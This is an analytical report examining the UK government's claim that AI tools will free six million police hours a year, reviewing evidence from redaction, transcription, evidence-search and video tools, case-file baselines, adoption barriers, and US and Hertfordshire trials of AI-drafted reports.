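In the white paper, the government credits one transcription tool with saving 33,000 investigator hours, its most specific claim about time already saved. The tool belongs to the Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme (TOEX), which targets crimes including modern slavery and the sexual exploitation of children.

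The tool became available to the programme's teams in July 2024. Crest Advisory's *Evaluation Pack* (2024), from the same month, gives an average accuracy of 98% for English and reports "consistent time savings". These savings were self-reported through local feedback. According to the TOEX Programme's *TOEX Economic Update*, Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy, had also independently evaluated TOEX, but that evaluation covered activity in 2021 and 2022, before the transcription tool existed.

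By August 2025, according to the UK government's *Police to get cutting edge technology to tackle grooming gangs*, 13 forces had used the programme's tools 12,500 times and saved 16,000 investigator hours and over £20 million. The time saved was about 1.3 hours per use (this reference's calculation), which is modest and believable for a tool that transcribes interviews. The government then paid to open the tools to every force, and by January 2026 the total savings had reached 33,000 hours and £42 million.

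Such growth is possible in under six months, but the two totals may not cover the same thing. In August the government attributed the 16,000 hours to the tools in general, whereas in January it attributed the 33,000 to transcription alone. It called the January figure an estimate but did not explain its method. Spread over the 18 months since the tool's release, 33,000 hours is about 22,000 a year, or less than 0.5% of six million (this reference's calculation). Wider use should raise that rate a good deal.

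The £42 million is harder to interpret, because almost all of it must represent something other than the time saved on transcription. If it were the value of the 33,000 hours saved, each hour would be worth about £1,270. The Home Office valued the redaction saving at £1.7 million for 11,000 days, or about £20.60 an hour. At that rate, 33,000 hours would be worth about £680,000. (The £1,270, £20.60 and £680,000 figures are this reference's calculations.)

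Much of the saving may be the cost of human translators whom police did not hire. The TOEX Programme has publicised a case in which a constabulary was quoted £2,000 and two weeks to translate 6,000 lines of Iraqi text. The programme's software did it in under five minutes for 83 pence. By mid-2024 the software had translated about 434 million characters. At the price per character quoted for the Iraqi text, human translators would have charged about £8.5 million for that work. This figure is this reference's own very approximate estimate, based on the software's running costs.

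"Opportunity savings" are savings only if the police would otherwise have paid for the work. In an investigation into trafficking through massage parlours in north-west England, the software translated messages from so many phones that human translation "would not have been financially possible", according to Crest Advisory. The translations helped officers protect victims and find money laundering they would otherwise have missed. This new police work was probably worth far more than it cost, but it freed no money or time. The term could cover both the Iraqi text and the massage parlour messages, and the total does not separate them.

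### Ten officers for the cost of one

The Home Office has funded a pilot of robotic process automation for several years, and more than 25 forces now benefit from it. The UK government bases its ten-to-one claim on "benefits data" and says the programme already saves the taxpayer more than it costs to run. It has not said which tasks the data covered or how long they took people before automation.

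Part of the ratio comes from software running around the clock. A program running all 168 hours of the week works about 4.5 times as long as an officer on five 7.5-hour shifts, or 37.5 hours (this reference's calculation). It would then need to work only a little more than twice as fast as a person to match ten people. Software could easily copy entries between databases that fast, or much faster.

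Software that can do ten officers' work frees ten officers only if ten were doing that work. If a force had two people merging duplicate records and a backlog that nobody touched, the software might clear the backlog and produce much better data, but it would free only two people. This should be the easiest of the tools here to measure, because a force can count the records and time people merging a sample by hand. The Home Office may well have made these measurements, but it has published only the slogan.

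### Searching evidence in Avon and Somerset

Avon and Somerset Police ran the best-known British trial of AI for sorting evidence, testing an Australian system called Söze. An investigator loads in videos, bank records, emails, messages and documents, and can search them all together instead of logging in to separate systems. Officials named triage projects like this one as one of the two main sources of their ratio.

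In September 2024, Vaughan reported in *AI tool that can do '81 years of detective work'* that Söze had reviewed the evidence from 27 complex cases in 30 hours, which would have taken a person 81 years. Scottish Legal News' *England* gave a time of six hours, five minutes and 55 seconds for what it called a data structuring analysis, and said that the manual work would have taken 81 years "in theory". The two times may refer to different stages of the job.

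The saving depends almost entirely on the 81 years, so the difference between six hours and 30 hardly affects it. Across 27 cases, 81 years works out at three years of full-time reading per case. In practice, officers sample the material, follow leads, search for names they know and stop when they have enough for a charge, rather than spend three years reading a single case file. A fair comparison would have set Söze against that kind of work, and the saving would have been far smaller. Such a system may be useful mostly for finding evidence that selective reading misses.

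Counting the 81 years as a saving would also have raised the hours-per-pound ratio substantially. At 1,800 hours a year, they come to about 146,000 hours. The force paid £448,500 for a year of Söze from October 2024, so the ratio would be 0.33 hours per pound, about twice the 0.16 needed for an average year's share of the £115 million to free six million hours (this reference's calculations). Officials may have left the trial out or counted it more cautiously, but a few triage projects measured this way would raise an average considerably.

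In June 2024 Avon and Somerset's police and crime commissioner (PCC) approved a 15-month "proof of value" using more cases, data and staff than a trial in 2023. The PCC's *Final Business Case* (2024) describes a plan to test Söze against the force's existing performance measures and gather evidence of where it could reduce costs.

In February 2026 the commissioner approved a three-year contract. Avon and Somerset PCC's *SOZE* (2026) lists the benefits shown over what had become an 18-month trial: better discovery of evidence, a good effect on officers' wellbeing and less reliance on specialists. It gives no figure for hours saved. It says "structured metrics" will track the benefits from then on, and the commissioner asked for six-monthly reports on how much people use the system.

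The force's reply to the freedom of information request is hard to reconcile with this. Avon and Somerset Police said it held no evaluations, audits or performance reviews of its AI systems, and no recorded information on their effect on efficiency. The request dated from September 2025, though the force answered it in 2026, and the person replying may not have counted a business case as an evaluation. But if the trial produced a measured saving, neither the force nor the commissioner has made it public.

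Generative AI, which can draft text such as case summaries, was at an even earlier stage. The same force worked with IBM in 2024-25 on a trial platform for it. The Police STAR Fund's *A generative AI platform for policing* describes AI in UK policing at the start of that project as limited to "proof-of-concept point solutions", meaning small trials of single-purpose tools. Officials calculated their average only a year or so later, so they can't have had many mature deployments to draw on.

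### Eight hundred hours of video

When the Home Office launched PoliceAI in June, its leading example of what early trials had shown was the kidnapping case, in which 800 hours of footage were reviewed in three hours. The Home Office did not name the force or the product in its announcement.

Without AI, officers would be more likely to watch all the footage in a kidnapping than in almost any other case, because a life may be at risk and police will put many people on it. But they would also be in a hurry, so they would probably start with the cameras nearest the victim's last known position, play the recordings at high speed and move on as soon as they saw the car. The table shows how much the time saved varies with what they would have watched. The alternatives are assumptions, and the calculations are this report's own.

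| What officers would have done without the software | Officer hours needed | Officer hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Watch all 800 hours at normal speed | 800 | 797 |
| Watch all 800 hours at four times normal speed | 200 | 197 |
| Watch a tenth of the footage at normal speed | 80 | 77 |
| Watch none of it, for lack of staff | 0 | −3 |

The table counts the three hours as an officer's time. If they were the computer's processing time, the officer might have spent less time, or much more, setting up the search and looking through the results. Someone also had to collect and load the recordings, which can be slow when they come from dozens of shops and homes with different camera systems.

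However, the guilty plea probably saved police work that the 800 hours do not include, since officers did not have to prepare for a full trial. Speed also matters in a kidnapping. Forty officers would have needed 20 hours to watch everything, and a victim could be harmed in that time.

The case seems to have been exceptional. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reported that two forces were testing a system that speeds up video search by 60%. If this means a search takes 60% less time, 800 hours of viewing would become 320, not three. The products may differ, but 60% is the more useful figure for planning a national programme, in which most searches will be for shoplifters and stolen cars.

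Suppliers also use examples like this. *Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police* (Arroyo, 2024), a post on the blog of the video-analysis company BriefCam, describes another kidnapping, in which police searched 1,200 hours of video and identified the suspect in under an hour. There is no reason to doubt the account, but a company selects its best customer story, and the number of hours of video shows how much the software can process, not how much work it saved.

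### How good the evidence is

Audio-visual redaction is the only task with a published comparison between the old method and the new one. The other figures are forecasts, estimates or single cases.

| Tool | Published result | Compared with | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual redaction | Up to 60%, or 990,000 hours a year nationally | Current practice on the same footage | Measured saving, scaled up with a model |
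| Text redaction, Bedfordshire | 9,525.6 hours a year | Two other products | Force's forecast, plus officers' stories |
| TOEX transcription | 33,000 hours to date | Nothing published | Estimate; early savings self-reported |
| Process automation | Ten officers' work for the cost of one | Nothing published | Home Office's own count |
| Söze evidence search | 81 years' work in 30 hours or less | A full manual review that no one would do | Theoretical saving |
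| Video search, kidnapping case | 800 hours in three hours | Nothing published | Single case, chosen by the Home Office |
| Video search, Cumbria | 1,200 hours in under an hour | Nothing published | Single case, chosen by the supplier |

The 33,000 hours for transcription is the only total in the table for time that police have supposedly already saved. The much larger redaction figure is a projection of what they would save if every force used the software well.

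Weak evidence of this kind is normal in policing. In 2024 the College of Policing worked with 20 forces and found that their methods for tracking the benefits of new technology were inconsistent and underdeveloped, according to the National Audit Office. Many had no system for recording what a new tool had achieved. The Policing Productivity Review had found the same problem and attributed it to a lack of evaluation funding, a shortage of analysts and a habit of planning measurement only after a project had started. Forces can't properly time the old method for comparison once every officer has the software.

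The College also runs a "practice bank" where forces share new ideas, including AI. Of its 329 entries in September 2025, 175 were graded "untested" and 131 "promising". Only 19 were graded "smarter practice", which the College thinks all forces should consider, and even that grade does not require a formal evaluation. Forces told the auditors they found it hard to work out which ideas would help them.

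The auditors singled out audio-visual redaction as a case where evaluation had worked well and had supported a bid for funding. That seems fair compared with the other cases, since someone did time the task. But their choice also shows how low the standard is, because the result was an upper limit from an unstated number of clips.

Andy Marsh, the head of the College, told the Public Accounts Committee in November 2025 that police would be "hampered in understanding what is hurting and what is working" until they had better data. Shortly before the white paper came out, he said that around 100 of the new practices the College knew of involved AI, and that its job was to test them rigorously and spread the ones that worked.

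Two such evaluations began in January 2026, the month of the white paper, and were due to finish in April. One covers tools that, like Söze, link and search digital evidence. The College of Policing's plan for it, *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*, notes that forces' own evaluations mostly suggest gains in productivity, but calls for "more robust impact evaluation" before wider adoption. The project would compare the tools' functions and costs, study how forces had introduced them and work out how their impact could be measured later, but would not measure that impact itself.

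The other evaluation is closer to the evidence needed for the 800-hour example. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* was to compare the costs and benefits of video-search tools in three forces on a consistent basis, including the time it takes to load the footage. Officials published the six million hours estimate before either project could report. The Home Office has also commissioned the College to develop a standard way for forces to calculate the hours that new technology saves.

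## Whether savings from a few tools carry over to other tasks and all 43 forces

Ministers expect redaction software to free about one million hours a year once all 43 forces use it. The other five million must come from different tasks, mainly disclosure, case files, CCTV, crime recording and translation. The Home Office has not said how many hours it expects to save on each. But police have estimated how much time they now spend on some of these tasks, which allows a rough check, because a tool cannot save more time than the task takes.

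### How long the paperwork takes now

The fullest estimates come from the *Policing Productivity Review* (2023), which focused on pre-charge files, the material that police send to the Crown Prosecution Service for a charging decision. It put the number of files at 179,690 in 2022-23 and the time needed to build an ordinary one at 14 hours. Multiplying these gives about 2.5 million hours a year (this reference's calculation).

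The 14-hour figure is unreliable. Durham reported 23 hours from a sample of 14 files, Kent 21 hours from a survey, Leicestershire 7.3 hours from 42 files and Merseyside 4.8 hours from 30. The 14-hour figure matches a simple average of the four forces. Weighting the three sampled forces by their number of files gives about nine hours, and a national total of 1.6 million hours. But Kent also put its average across all cases, including complex ones, at 63 hours, which would make the national total 11.3 million. The nine-hour average and both national totals are this report's calculations. The amount of work that AI might shorten is therefore uncertain by a factor of seven.

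When the Home Office announced its disclosure reforms in July, it quoted another of the review's figures, that officers spent 532,000 hours in 2022-23 on files that never led to a charge. That figure is the same 14 hours per file multiplied by about 38,000 files. Even if AI did all of this work, it would account for only about a tenth of the missing five million hours.

The review team also used multiplication to get its figure for redacting text, about 770,000 hours a year. A police chiefs' exercise in 2023 had sampled 99 files from five forces and found an average of 129 pages of unused material (relevant material that the prosecution does not rely on) per file. Thames Valley Police had allowed two minutes to review and redact a page. The team applied both numbers to all 179,690 files. If a page takes one minute instead, the total is 386,000 hours (this reference's calculation).

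The review team then assumed that software could cut the 770,000 hours by 80%, based on a figure from Bedfordshire. They say time-and-motion studies there showed savings of 80% to 92% over the existing method. Such studies would be better evidence than the force's anecdotes about individual officers, but the review does not say how large they were. The force's account gives 92% as the product's accuracy, so someone may have confused the two figures. Many forces have probably made this saving already.

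The review also casts some doubt on the one million hours for audio and video. The same 99 files contained an average of 49 minutes of recordings, or about 147,000 hours across all files, which is fairly close to the 183,000 hours implied by the Home Office's estimate. But the review allowed 1.5 hours of work for each hour of recording, while the later review behind the Home Office's estimate found nine. At the lower rate the whole task takes 220,000 hours a year, so a 60% cut would save 132,000 hours instead of 990,000 (this reference's calculations). The nine-hour figure is probably nearer the truth, because it is newer and draws on 16 forces, and blurring faces by hand is slow. Even so, two official studies differ sixfold on the best-documented task in the programme.

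### What the national time survey adds

The best source on how police spend their time is the Home Office's *Police Activity Survey (second edition)* (2026). For a week in February 2023, operational officers and staff in 35 forces recorded what they did on each shift, for a total of 6.1 million hours. The Metropolitan Police, the largest force, did not take part. If every week were like that one, the 35 forces would work about 317 million hours a year. The promised six million would be just under 2% of that (this reference's calculations), which makes the claim sound modest.

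The survey had no separate category for disclosure, redaction, CCTV or translation. Respondents could choose "paperwork/case file prep" or "officially recording crime", but the Home Office's report does not give either one's share of total time. It does give shares for paperwork unrelated to any incident (6.2%) and for checking paperwork, for example by supervisors (3.7%). Over a year, those would come to roughly 20 million and 12 million hours (this reference's calculations).

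Non-incident paperwork is probably the most promising source of the missing five million hours. A general writing assistant that cut it by a quarter would supply all of them. In her June speech, Jones announced a centre of excellence for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, run with Kent Police. But ministers have not credited the six million hours to such tools, and the projects behind the hours-per-pound ratio mostly redacted or sorted evidence. The survey also does not show what the paperwork consists of, and some of it may be forms that a force could abolish.

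### How much each task would have to yield

The table shows how much the time spent on each of five tasks would have to fall for each to save one million hours. It also lists a few other tasks that the programme covers. The totals and percentages are this reference's calculations, mostly from the review's figures.

| Task | Hours spent a year | Basis | Cut needed to free one million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
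| Building case files, apart from redaction | 2.0 million | 179,690 files at 14 hours, less the fifth spent on redaction | 50% |
| Redacting text | 0.77 million | 129 pages a file at two minutes a page | Impossible |
| Recording crimes | Up to 10.8 million | Scaled up from the forecast effect of simpler recording rules | At least 9% |
| Logging calls and incidents | 3.7 million | 16 million incidents at 14 minutes each | 27% |
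| Disclosure outside the case-file figure | No baseline | | Unknown |
| Reviewing CCTV | No baseline | | Unknown |
| Translating and transcribing | No baseline | | Unknown |

The baseline for crime recording, which looks like the easiest source of savings, is the least reliable in the table. The review expected simpler rules to remove 4% of crime reports and save up to 433,000 hours, or about 1.8 hours for each report removed. Applying that to every report gives 10.8 million hours. But much of the 1.8 hours may go on dealing with a duplicate case after it is recorded, and a tool that suggests the right offence would not reduce that time.

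Without crime recording, the known baselines total about 6.5 million hours, and AI would have to remove 77% of the work to free five million. With crime recording, they total 17.3 million, and a 29% cut would be enough. Good software could believably cut 29% of the work but not 77%, so the plausibility of the estimate depends a great deal on crime recording, which nobody has timed properly.

CCTV tools could also save many hours. A tool that cut viewing time by 60%, as in the trial by two forces, would free a million hours a year if police now spent about 1.7 million hours a year watching footage. That is an average of 17 minutes for each of the 5.9 million crime reports implied by the review (this reference's calculation). Police may well spend that long, and a force could check by asking a sample of investigators to log their viewing time for a month. Translation and transcription are less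 likely to save a million hours. The one transcription tool with a published total has saved about 22,000 hours a year, so its savings would have to grow 45-fold.

Process automation may also account for some of the remaining hours. Avon and Somerset told the review that software had handled 4.1 million cases in 44 automated processes since 2019, freeing 200,000 hours. That is about three minutes a case, which is credible for copying data between systems. If the force saved those hours over four years, and every force matched it, the national saving would be a little over two million hours a year (this reference's calculation). But more than 25 forces already benefit from the Home Office's automation pilot, so some of this saving has already been made.

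### Multiplying by 43

Police chiefs have scaled up local savings before. Their claim that technology could free 15 million hours a year began with 64 projects that forces reported to the review. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser estimated that the projects saved a total of 347,656 hours a year. Multiplying that total by 43, the number of forces, gives 14.9 million hours.

The multiplication is right only if each project was running in just one force of average size and every other force could gain as much from it. A project already running in ten forces could expand to only 33 more. The review team admitted that the calculation did not account for "the complexity of national adoption".

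The 64 projects are still a useful guide to scale. They saved an average of about 5,400 hours each, so saving the missing five million hours at that rate would take about 920 new projects, or 21 in every force (this reference's calculations). AI tools may save more than the average project did, but a force has to buy, connect and test each one and train staff to use it.

### Why good tools spread slowly

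The National Audit Office found that police in England and Wales took 13 years to go from first trialling body-worn cameras to using them in every force. It also found that only six forces were using enhanced video response, in which an officer deals with a non-urgent call by video, although trials had shown benefits. That count understates slightly how far the idea had spread, because Kent and at least five other forces were already running a similar scheme called rapid video response.

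No force has a duty to adopt a new tool. In 2011 the Home Office tried to make forces buy computer systems together, but failed because they resisted. The College of Policing and the Home Secretary share a legal power to regulate police procedures, but the College has rarely used it. The *Policing Productivity Review* blamed "force exceptionalism", each force's belief that its circumstances are unique. Chiefs also have good reasons to be selective, because the College recommended only 22 of the 922 innovations it had identified since May 2024 for use everywhere.

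Old computer systems are a harder obstacle to overcome. Forces spend about £2 billion a year on technology, 97% of it on maintaining what they have. A tool that drafts a case file needs to read the force's crime records, and most forces keep these in different systems that share little information. In Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* (2026), Metropolitan Police commissioner Mark Rowley warned that poor data integration within and between forces could hold back progress. Some forces also lack the staff to connect their systems. On average, 5% of police staff work in computing roles, but at least one force has nobody in such a role.

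Funding has also been unreliable. In 2024-25 the Treasury promised £234 million over four years for police technology, then withdrew everything after the first year. The Home Office cut its spending on productivity programmes from £105 million to £50 million. It didn't allocate the 2025-26 funding for redaction software until March 2025, so forces had to bid, choose a supplier and install the software within one financial year.

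Slow adoption reduces the total. By June 2026, the Home Office had supported 26 forces with redaction software, two years after that work began. If the tools worked as well as the Home Office hopes but only 26 forces of average size used them, they would free 3.6 million hours a year instead of six million (this reference's calculation). A supported force may also have few users. About 100 people across two forces, Devon & Cornwall and Dorset, were trying the software this summer.

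### What PoliceAI can change

PoliceAI deals with several of these problems. It tests models for all forces, subsidises licences and has £75 million over three years, so forces can plan beyond the current financial year. It can also help pay for what Jones called "business change", the reorganisation that is often left out when forces buy software. The whole package's £47 million a year is a large increase for new technology, since only about £60 million, or 3% of police technology spending, goes on anything other than old systems (this reference's calculation).

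The subsidies look smaller when divided among the forces. If PoliceAI gave away its entire budget, each force would receive about £580,000 a year (this reference's calculation). Avon and Somerset paid £448,500 for one year of Söze, an evidence-search system. National contracts should lower prices, but PoliceAI also has to pay for its own work. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* puts PoliceAI's staff at around 50, which is enough to test models properly but is only about one person per force for the slower task of helping detectives change how they work.

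PoliceAI cannot fix the records of 43 separate forces. The planned National Police Service might, but the government has a poor history with shared systems. When the Home Affairs Committee opened its inquiry in November, it noted that officials had abandoned attempts to modernise the Police National Database because the work did not meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality.

### Pilots in 2026-27, every force by 2028

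The main new test of the estimate will be the digital-evidence pilots planned for up to ten forces in 2026-27, before the national rollout. *Launch of PoliceAI* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2026), a notice on a police science website, repeats the Home Office's statement that this will free "millions of hours per year".

"Millions" of hours means at least two million, which is as much time as police spend on all case-file work apart from redaction, if the 14-hour estimate is right. Saving that much may be possible, because the pilots also cover searching phones and laptops earlier in an investigation, which the case-file figure may omit. But the promise was made before the pilots started, and without any estimate of how long that searching takes.

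Neither PoliceAI nor the Home Office appears to have published results from the pilots, or a list of the forces taking part, by early December. They have until March, so this is not a sign of failure, but the only evidence from PoliceAI's own programme will arrive just as the national rollout is due to start.

The timetable after that is tight. If the pilots in ten forces finish in March 2027, the other 33 forces must start using the tools in the 21 months to the end of 2028, or about one every 19 days. Redaction software spread at roughly one force a month. Even if PoliceAI managed the faster pace, and each force saved time at its full rate from the first day, about 4.7 million hours would be freed during 2028. The rate would reach six million a year only at the end of 2028. All these rates and totals are this reference's calculations. The later deadline of 2028-29 helps somewhat.

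Some pilots will and should fail. Amin (2026), in *Revealed*, reported in September that five East Midlands forces were ending their part in a data project with the American company Palantir after the regional unit in charge decided not to take it forward. That was a surveillance programme, so it provides little evidence about redaction or case files. But it shows that forces will drop a prominent tool after trying it, and the estimate of six million hours does not visibly allow for that.

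A national instruction in October may also slow the work on case files. According to Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, forces in England and Wales must pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice, including preparing court statements. A pause of a few months would do little harm to a target for 2028, but a lasting ban on using AI to draft evidence would rule out some of the savings the target depends on.

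### The disclosure reforms

The government's other main source of new savings is the promised law on using AI to review evidence. The law follows an independent review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, whose key recommendations the Home Office accepted on 14 July. Until the law changes, officers must still summarise files themselves under guidance from 1996, so even a force with excellent software could use only some of its functions.

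The five million hours therefore depend more on the reforms than on any single product. The Home Office agreed to set up a national forum of police, prosecutors, judges and officials to oversee disclosure technology, and to explore a pilot of a more intensive disclosure process for the largest cases. But it gave no date for the legislation. Police can test summaries in the meantime, but they cannot count on the full saving in 2027 unless Parliament acts quickly.

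Changing the rules can also save time without AI. The *Policing Productivity Review* found that a 17-part form introduced at the end of 2020 added an average of three hours to each case file, or 540,000 hours a year. The review suggested scrapping the form or keeping it only for Crown Court cases, and backed sharing unredacted files with prosecutors before a charge. Ministers could make either change for almost nothing. Software could not then save the same hours again, but an official count of "hours freed" might easily credit them to PoliceAI.

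### Whether better models make the old ratio too low

A supporter of the estimate can fairly answer much of this by pointing to how fast AI models have improved. The ratio came from projects that forces ran up to early 2026, many of them with tools designed a year or two earlier. In 2023 the review team listed AI as a subject for later study, and police were only beginning to look at the market for video redaction. Three years later, the Home Office cited software that translated half a million e-books' worth of data at once and helped to catch an organised crime gang. AI has gone from blurring faces in 2024 to reading a witness statement, comparing it with phone records and drafting a summary, and the model that forces buy in 2028 will probably do this better and more cheaply.

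Improved tools could fully offset slow adoption. If new tools save twice as many hours per user as the old ones, half the forces could deliver the full six million. Better tools could also save time on work that the earlier projects didn't cover, such as the 20 million hours of general paperwork. The true figure might therefore be higher than six million, and it would be a mistake to treat the estimate as either a maximum or a minimum.

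Better models help much less with tasks that software already does well. Cutting the time spent on video redaction by 90% instead of 60% would save about 500,000 more hours (this reference's calculation), and almost nothing would then remain to save on that task. Better models also don't shorten procurement, connect old databases or change the law. They may make some delays worse, because PoliceAI will have to repeat its tests each time a supplier replaces the underlying model, and a cautious chief constable may wait for the next version.

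The workload is growing too. The average case file held six items of unused material in 2020 and 16 in 2023. Nearly a third of adults now have a smart doorbell, according to The Police Foundation's *Police must embrace digital citizen evidence or risk losing public confidence* (2026), and police must cope with the volume of digital material the public sends them. If evidence doubles by 2028 and software halves the time needed for each item, investigators will spend as many hours on it as they do now. The Home Office could fairly say that AI had halved the hours they would otherwise have needed, but officers would have no more time for other work.

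## How checking and errors reduce the time saved

Suppose an officer takes 60 minutes to write a document, and an AI tool drafts it in 10. If the officer then spends 25 minutes checking the draft against the evidence and correcting it, the saving falls from 50 minutes to 25, before counting any time spent on training or set-up.

Some errors will get past the officer. Suppose one document in 200 contains a mistake that takes 40 hours to put right, because a prosecutor returns the file, a detective interviews the witness again and a supervisor goes through the officer's other cases. Spread over 200 documents, that costs 12 minutes each and reduces the net saving to 13 minutes. At one such mistake in every 96 documents, the tool would save nothing. Officers make mistakes by hand too, so only the extra errors count against the software. (The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

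The Home Office has not said whether the projects behind its ratio reported gross or net savings. If the savings were gross, and checking took half the time saved, as in the example, the six million hours would become three million (this reference's calculation). The projects probably reported a mixture of the two, since a force that times a whole job has already counted the checking.

### US trials of AI-written reports

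The best controlled evidence on police writing comes from the United States, where patrol officers write a report on each incident. Axon, the largest maker of body-worn cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn it into a narrative. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and approves it. Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said colleagues testing the tool spent 82% less time on reports.

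Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested that claim with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then compared 755 reports. They took the times from the police records system, which logs when an officer opens and submits each report, rather than from officers' own estimates. These times include checking and correcting, so the trial measured something close to the net saving.

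The study found no significant time saving. In the main analysis, AI-assisted reports took about 30 minutes less, but the margin of error was plus or minus 78 minutes (this reference's calculation), so the estimate is too imprecise to show a saving. A few extremely long reports, perhaps ones officers left open while doing other work, distorted the average. With the longest 5% excluded, AI-assisted reports took about three minutes more than the usual 47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison using a year of data and 6,084 reports also found no significant effect.

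The trial rules out a saving anywhere near 82%, but a modest saving is still possible. The version of the analysis that measures percentage changes is consistent with anything from a 20% cut in writing time to a 20% increase (this reference's calculation from the published margins).

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Many officers already use templates for common offences, so they had less writing to save. Much of a police report is also data entry, with a separate record for each witness, suspect and piece of property, which Draft One did not do. If the narrative takes 20 minutes of a 55-minute report, a tool that halves that time saves only ten minutes. The officers also had little practice, since the core of their training was a 17-minute video.

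Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after trying Draft One for three months. The force decided not to keep it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group. The deputy chief had hoped for "significant time savings" but said that reviewing the drafts reduced them. Officers also had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). This was the force's own judgement, without a control group or published timings, so it is weaker evidence than Manchester's. But the force had no obvious reason to play down a product it had hoped would work.

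### Errors that get past a reviewer

In a later experiment on report quality, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 sergeants and more senior officers, who had spent an average of about 22 years approving such documents. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the technology. The reviewers did no better than a coin flip at identifying the Draft One reports.

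The supervisors nevertheless rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. They also thought these reports were less complete, yet approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%. If supervisors elsewhere do the same, their approval is a weak safeguard against errors and omissions.

The reviewers judged how accurate each report seemed without checking it against the camera footage, so the experiment does not show how many false statements remained. The accuracy result was also one of several comparisons and could be partly luck, although the estimates on every measure pointed the same way. Better evidence is hard to get because, as EFF complained in 2025, police chiefs and outside researchers have no meaningful way to audit how officers use Draft One.

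*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026), by two American criminologists, describes the early evidence as "unpromising". It describes a test in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although in the footage she had said there were no threats. An officer caught the error while trying the tool on an old case. The false sentence would have looked normal to anyone who read the report without checking the recording.

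### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

There is also British evidence, from a much smaller and rougher test. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire Constabulary officers used in video interviews with domestic abuse victims. ADA produced a draft witness statement in two or three minutes, but the average incident took 18.5 minutes longer with the tool than without it, enough to add 43 to 67 minutes of work to a shift.

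The increase was larger when there was a crime to investigate. Those calls took six minutes longer and their paperwork 48 minutes longer, compared with two and 12 minutes for calls that did not involve a crime. ADA therefore seems to have added nearly an hour of work per case to the cases it was meant for. The overall average increase of 18.5 minutes implies that about 11% of calls were investigations (this reference's calculation), which is also the share that needed a statement.

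These figures come from few incidents, the force did not assign cases at random, and ADA was in its first version. Even calls without a crime took 14 minutes longer, probably for reasons that had little to do with checking witness statements. Officers may have been learning the software or using it on harder cases. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird called the evidence on productivity inconclusive and supported testing a second version.

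Most of the users interviewed said that ADA made statements faster to prepare. That is a good reason to be wary of self-reported savings, including the early ones for transcription in England. The benefit also varied. An officer with dyslexia described a "huge" time saving, while experienced writers tended to spend longer correcting the drafts.

Some of the errors would have been hard to notice. ADA invented a passage in which a witness said the weather was clear and nothing blocked her view, details that real statements often contain. For another interview, an officer wrote that a man had knocked the phone out of the victim's hand, but ADA wrote that he had taken it and disconnected her emergency call. A reviewer would need to replay the interview to know which was right.

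The tool also created work later in the case. If a case goes to court, prosecutors and the defence need to know about the AI transcript and any changes to it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected each case to produce at least three additional documents, which an officer must declare to prosecutors, redact and supply on request. They also heard that other officers had begun checking the statements a second time. A trial that measured time only until the first officer approved the draft would have missed this extra work.

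### How far the results transfer

Incident reports are not among PoliceAI's first priorities. An American report is mostly one officer's account of one event, whereas an English case file contains statements, exhibits and schedules for a prosecutor. The Home Office therefore cannot take a percentage from the trials and subtract it from six million hours.

They are most relevant to tools that write. *LLM Evaluation*, a policy brief by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), lists witness statements and summaries for charging decisions among the possible police uses of language models. When a case file assistant drafts a summary, the officer still has to compare fluent text with what happened, as in Manchester. That may be easier with a case file, because the evidence is already in it and the software could link each sentence to its source.

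Draft One ran on GPT-4 in the Manchester trial. Models are much better now, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes and could fill in some of the forms that limited the saving. A repeat of the trial might well find a benefit, but officers would still have to read the draft against the evidence, which takes time even when they find nothing wrong.

Short tasks leave little time for checking. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, an officer in an Indiana town complained that errors by Form One, Axon's form-filling tool, made a 30-second form take three minutes. This is only one user's complaint, but a tool can save at most 30 seconds on a 30-second form, so a single correction can use up the time saved on several forms.

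### What each task costs to check

Checking is quick when a mistake is visible in the output and slower when the reviewer must go back to the source. It is slowest when the software has left something out. The table gives this reference's own assessment of how this applies to the main tools in the programme.

| Output | How a person can check it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Video with faces blurred | Watch the edited video | A face that appears for a fraction of a second |
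| Transcript | Read it while listening to the recording | A missing "not" |
| Translation | Ask someone who knows both languages | Almost any error, if the officer knows only English |
| CCTV match | Watch the clip | The same person in footage the software rejected |
| Case summary | Compare each claim with the evidence | An important fact the summary omits |
| Files sorted for disclosure | Read the rejected files, or a sample of them | One document that would help the defence |

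Redaction does well on this test. An officer can watch an hour of edited video in an hour and see any face the software failed to blur. Manual redaction of the same video takes nine hours, so a 60% cut would leave 3.6 hours, more than enough for this check.

Disclosure is at the other extreme. Suppose software sorts the documents in a fraud case and rejects four million as irrelevant. Reading them all at one a minute would take about 67,000 hours. An officer could instead read a random sample of 3,000 in 50 hours. If none of the sample were relevant, the officer could be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 of the rejected documents were. That could still leave up to about 4,000 relevant documents, and one of them might be a message that clears the defendant (this reference's calculations).

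As with Söze, the software should be compared with officers who read selectively, so it can be an improvement without being perfect. But it might take more police time than the old method, because someone has to read what it finds.

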